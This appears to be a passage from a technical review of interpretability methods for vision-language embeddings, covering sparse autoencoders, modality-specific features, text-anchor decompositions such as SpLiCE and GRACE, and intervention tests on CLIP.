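A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, so it doesn't need a vocabulary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE, which uses a fixed dictionary of text embeddings, with the method of *Discover-then-Name*, which learns its dictionary. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) also decomposes images using image embeddings alone, and uses text only to make approximate labels or interpret the result. These methods can reconstruct an image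 embedding without comparing it to text, but they have to compare across the modality gap when they name a direction after a nearby word.

The gap shows up differently when an autoencoder learns from images and texts together. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on MSCOCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, a model that combines images and text in a different way. For each learned feature, they measured how much of its activity came from images:

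$$\frac{\bar z_{\text{image}}}{\bar z_{\text{image}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's average activation. A value of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only texts do. Almost all the features were close to one of these extremes, in all four models. The pattern was stronger still when they gave more weight to the most active features.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features in CLIP-type models are activated by only one modality, although their directions have almost nothing to do with modality. When they used each feature's direction to guess whether an embedding came from an image or a text, many directions did little better than chance. The existence of features that only one modality activates therefore doesn't imply that the models have separate concepts for images and texts.

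They attribute this to the autoencoder's threshold. Suppose that along a "dog" direction, dog photos score 0.30 and other photos 0.10, while captions about dogs score 0.26 and other captions 0.06. Being about a dog adds 0.20, and being an image adds 0.04. A feature that activates above 0.28 will therefore respond to dog photos but not to captions. If half the photos and half the captions are about dogs, mean-centring each modality changes the scores to 0.10 for dogs and −0.10 for everything else, so one threshold works for both modalities.

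They also looked for pairs of features that connect the modalities. A pair scores highly if the two features point in similar directions and one activates on images whose captions activate the other. For instance, they linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of related text features. An image feature may therefore correspond to several descriptions, so naming it after the nearest word can be too narrow.

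The features may not be stable. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of all activity. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained the autoencoder with other random seeds, the average similarity between runs was 0.92 for those 512 features but 0.16 across all 4,096. Rare features can look meaningful (one responded to yaks) but may not reappear in a second run.

Later work changed the training to encourage shared features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) treats split dictionaries as a bias of ordinary autoencoders. It trains an autoencoder on matching image-text pairs, with a penalty that encourages both members of a pair to use the same features. *Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP's own training and reports features that respond to both modalities.

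*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, adds a small reward to autoencoder training for giving an image and its caption similar activations. This reward could create shared features that the vision-language model doesn't have, so they first tested it on artificial data. When images and texts used different directions for the same concepts, the ordinary and modified autoencoders recovered the true features about equally well. When the directions were identical, the modified autoencoder did better, with a matching accuracy of 0.52 versus 0.29.

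On six released models, most of the modified autoencoder's features responded to both modalities, and its reconstructions were almost as accurate as the ordinary version's. The number of single-modality features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, not only on the model. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that the share of alignment due to shared features rose more than tenfold across models, but in their results the ratio of shared to single-modality contributions rose that much only for CLIP ViT-B/32, from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

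They report that deleting the remaining single-modality features nearly closed the gap and preserved retrieval. Recall fell by at most 0.021 on their measure for five of the models, but by 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32. The deleted features included some for badly cropped images and others for patterns of names in text. A bad crop may be easy to see but hard to describe in a caption-like phrase, so a vocabulary built from captions could miss it.

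### Removing a word and watching the output

None of the tests so far shows that a word in a description affects what the model does. This problem doesn't depend on the gap. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* applies SpLiCE to text embeddings, using anchors that are also text, and acknowledges that it includes no intervention test.

Bhalla and colleagues ran such tests on photographs of celebrities. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then tried to detect glasses and classify gender from the edited embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent for glasses, but only from 97 to 96 for gender. With trained linear classifiers, it fell from 88 to 59 per cent for glasses and from 89 to 85 for gender.

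A short calculation shows how much of this to expect. Before scaling, deleting word k lowers the score of label t by

$$w_k\,c_k\cdot t.$$

The anchor "glasses" and a label about glasses are very similar, so the edit must lower the score whenever the word has a positive weight. The useful findings are that photos with glasses evidently had positive weights for the word and that gender was almost unaffected. But the edit changes SpLiCE's reconstruction, which agrees with CLIP only part of the time. To learn what CLIP itself relies on, one could subtract the same direction from the original embedding and compare the effect with that of subtracting a random word of equal weight.

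Tests on the Waterbirds photographs have a clearer target, because classifiers are known to confuse the bird with its background. Bhalla and colleagues removed "forest", "bamboo" and similar words from a linear classifier built on SpLiCE's weights. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 60 per cent, while that for landbirds on land fell by one percentage point.

Gandelsman and colleagues intervened on CLIP's image encoder itself. They read the phrases for each head, picked out by hand those concerned with places, and replaced the output of these heads with its average. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. The table gives the intact model's zero-shot accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and the change in percentage points after each removal:

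| Model | Accuracy when intact | Change without location heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

This is the best evidence here that text labels can identify something a model uses. In all three models, removing heads chosen by their labels raised accuracy more than removing random heads. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 25 points with the chosen heads removed and by 10 with random heads removed, so the labels account for about 15 points of the gain. They account for 5 or 6 points in the other two models.

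An example from Peirone and colleagues is harder to interpret. They compared two similar videos, removed one word from the descriptions and measured the similarity again. It fell noticeably with SpLiCE and hardly changed with GRACE, which they count in GRACE's favour because the videos still had the same subject and location. This stability is useful if the removed word was a mistake. But the similarity would also hardly change if the word had no effect, so the example can't show that GRACE's words matter individually.

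### When relative scores are enough

Many uses of text anchors need only comparisons. Comparing many photos on one word is safe even without centring, because the word's baseline is the same for every photo. Comparing different words for one photo is riskier, because their baselines can differ.

Bhalla and colleagues made the safer kind of comparison with photos of cars from 1991 to 2012. Although the weights have no meaningful unit, those of "convertible" and "yellow" followed the true shares of such cars from year to year. They also used the concepts to find a bias in CIFAR-100. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", whereas the words for men's clothing were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". An inspection confirmed that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

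Relative scores can also locate an object within a single image. Gandelsman and colleagues split the embedding by image patch, scored each patch against a class name, then subtracted the average score over all class names. Using the results, they correctly classified 75.2 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six other methods.

Similarity scores based on descriptions in words can match human judgements better than scores based on the original embeddings. Peirone and colleagues tested this with human judgements of the similarity between two videos. The rank correlation with these judgements was 0.52 for the original embeddings, 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.56 for GRACE's. The improvement with GRACE came mostly from judgements about the videos' location and main subjects.

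Such results justify using the words as leads, but the words still need checking. In SpLiCE's descriptions of ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common word, although every photo in the class shows a real person. GRACE's strongest word for rickshaws was "tokyo", and one of its top words for oscilloscopes was "casio g", apparently because both oscilloscopes and Casio watches have digital displays. These words may reveal associations that CLIP learned from its captions, or they may only be the closest words available. The photos show that there are no dolls, but finding out whether "doll" affects the model's predictions requires removing it.
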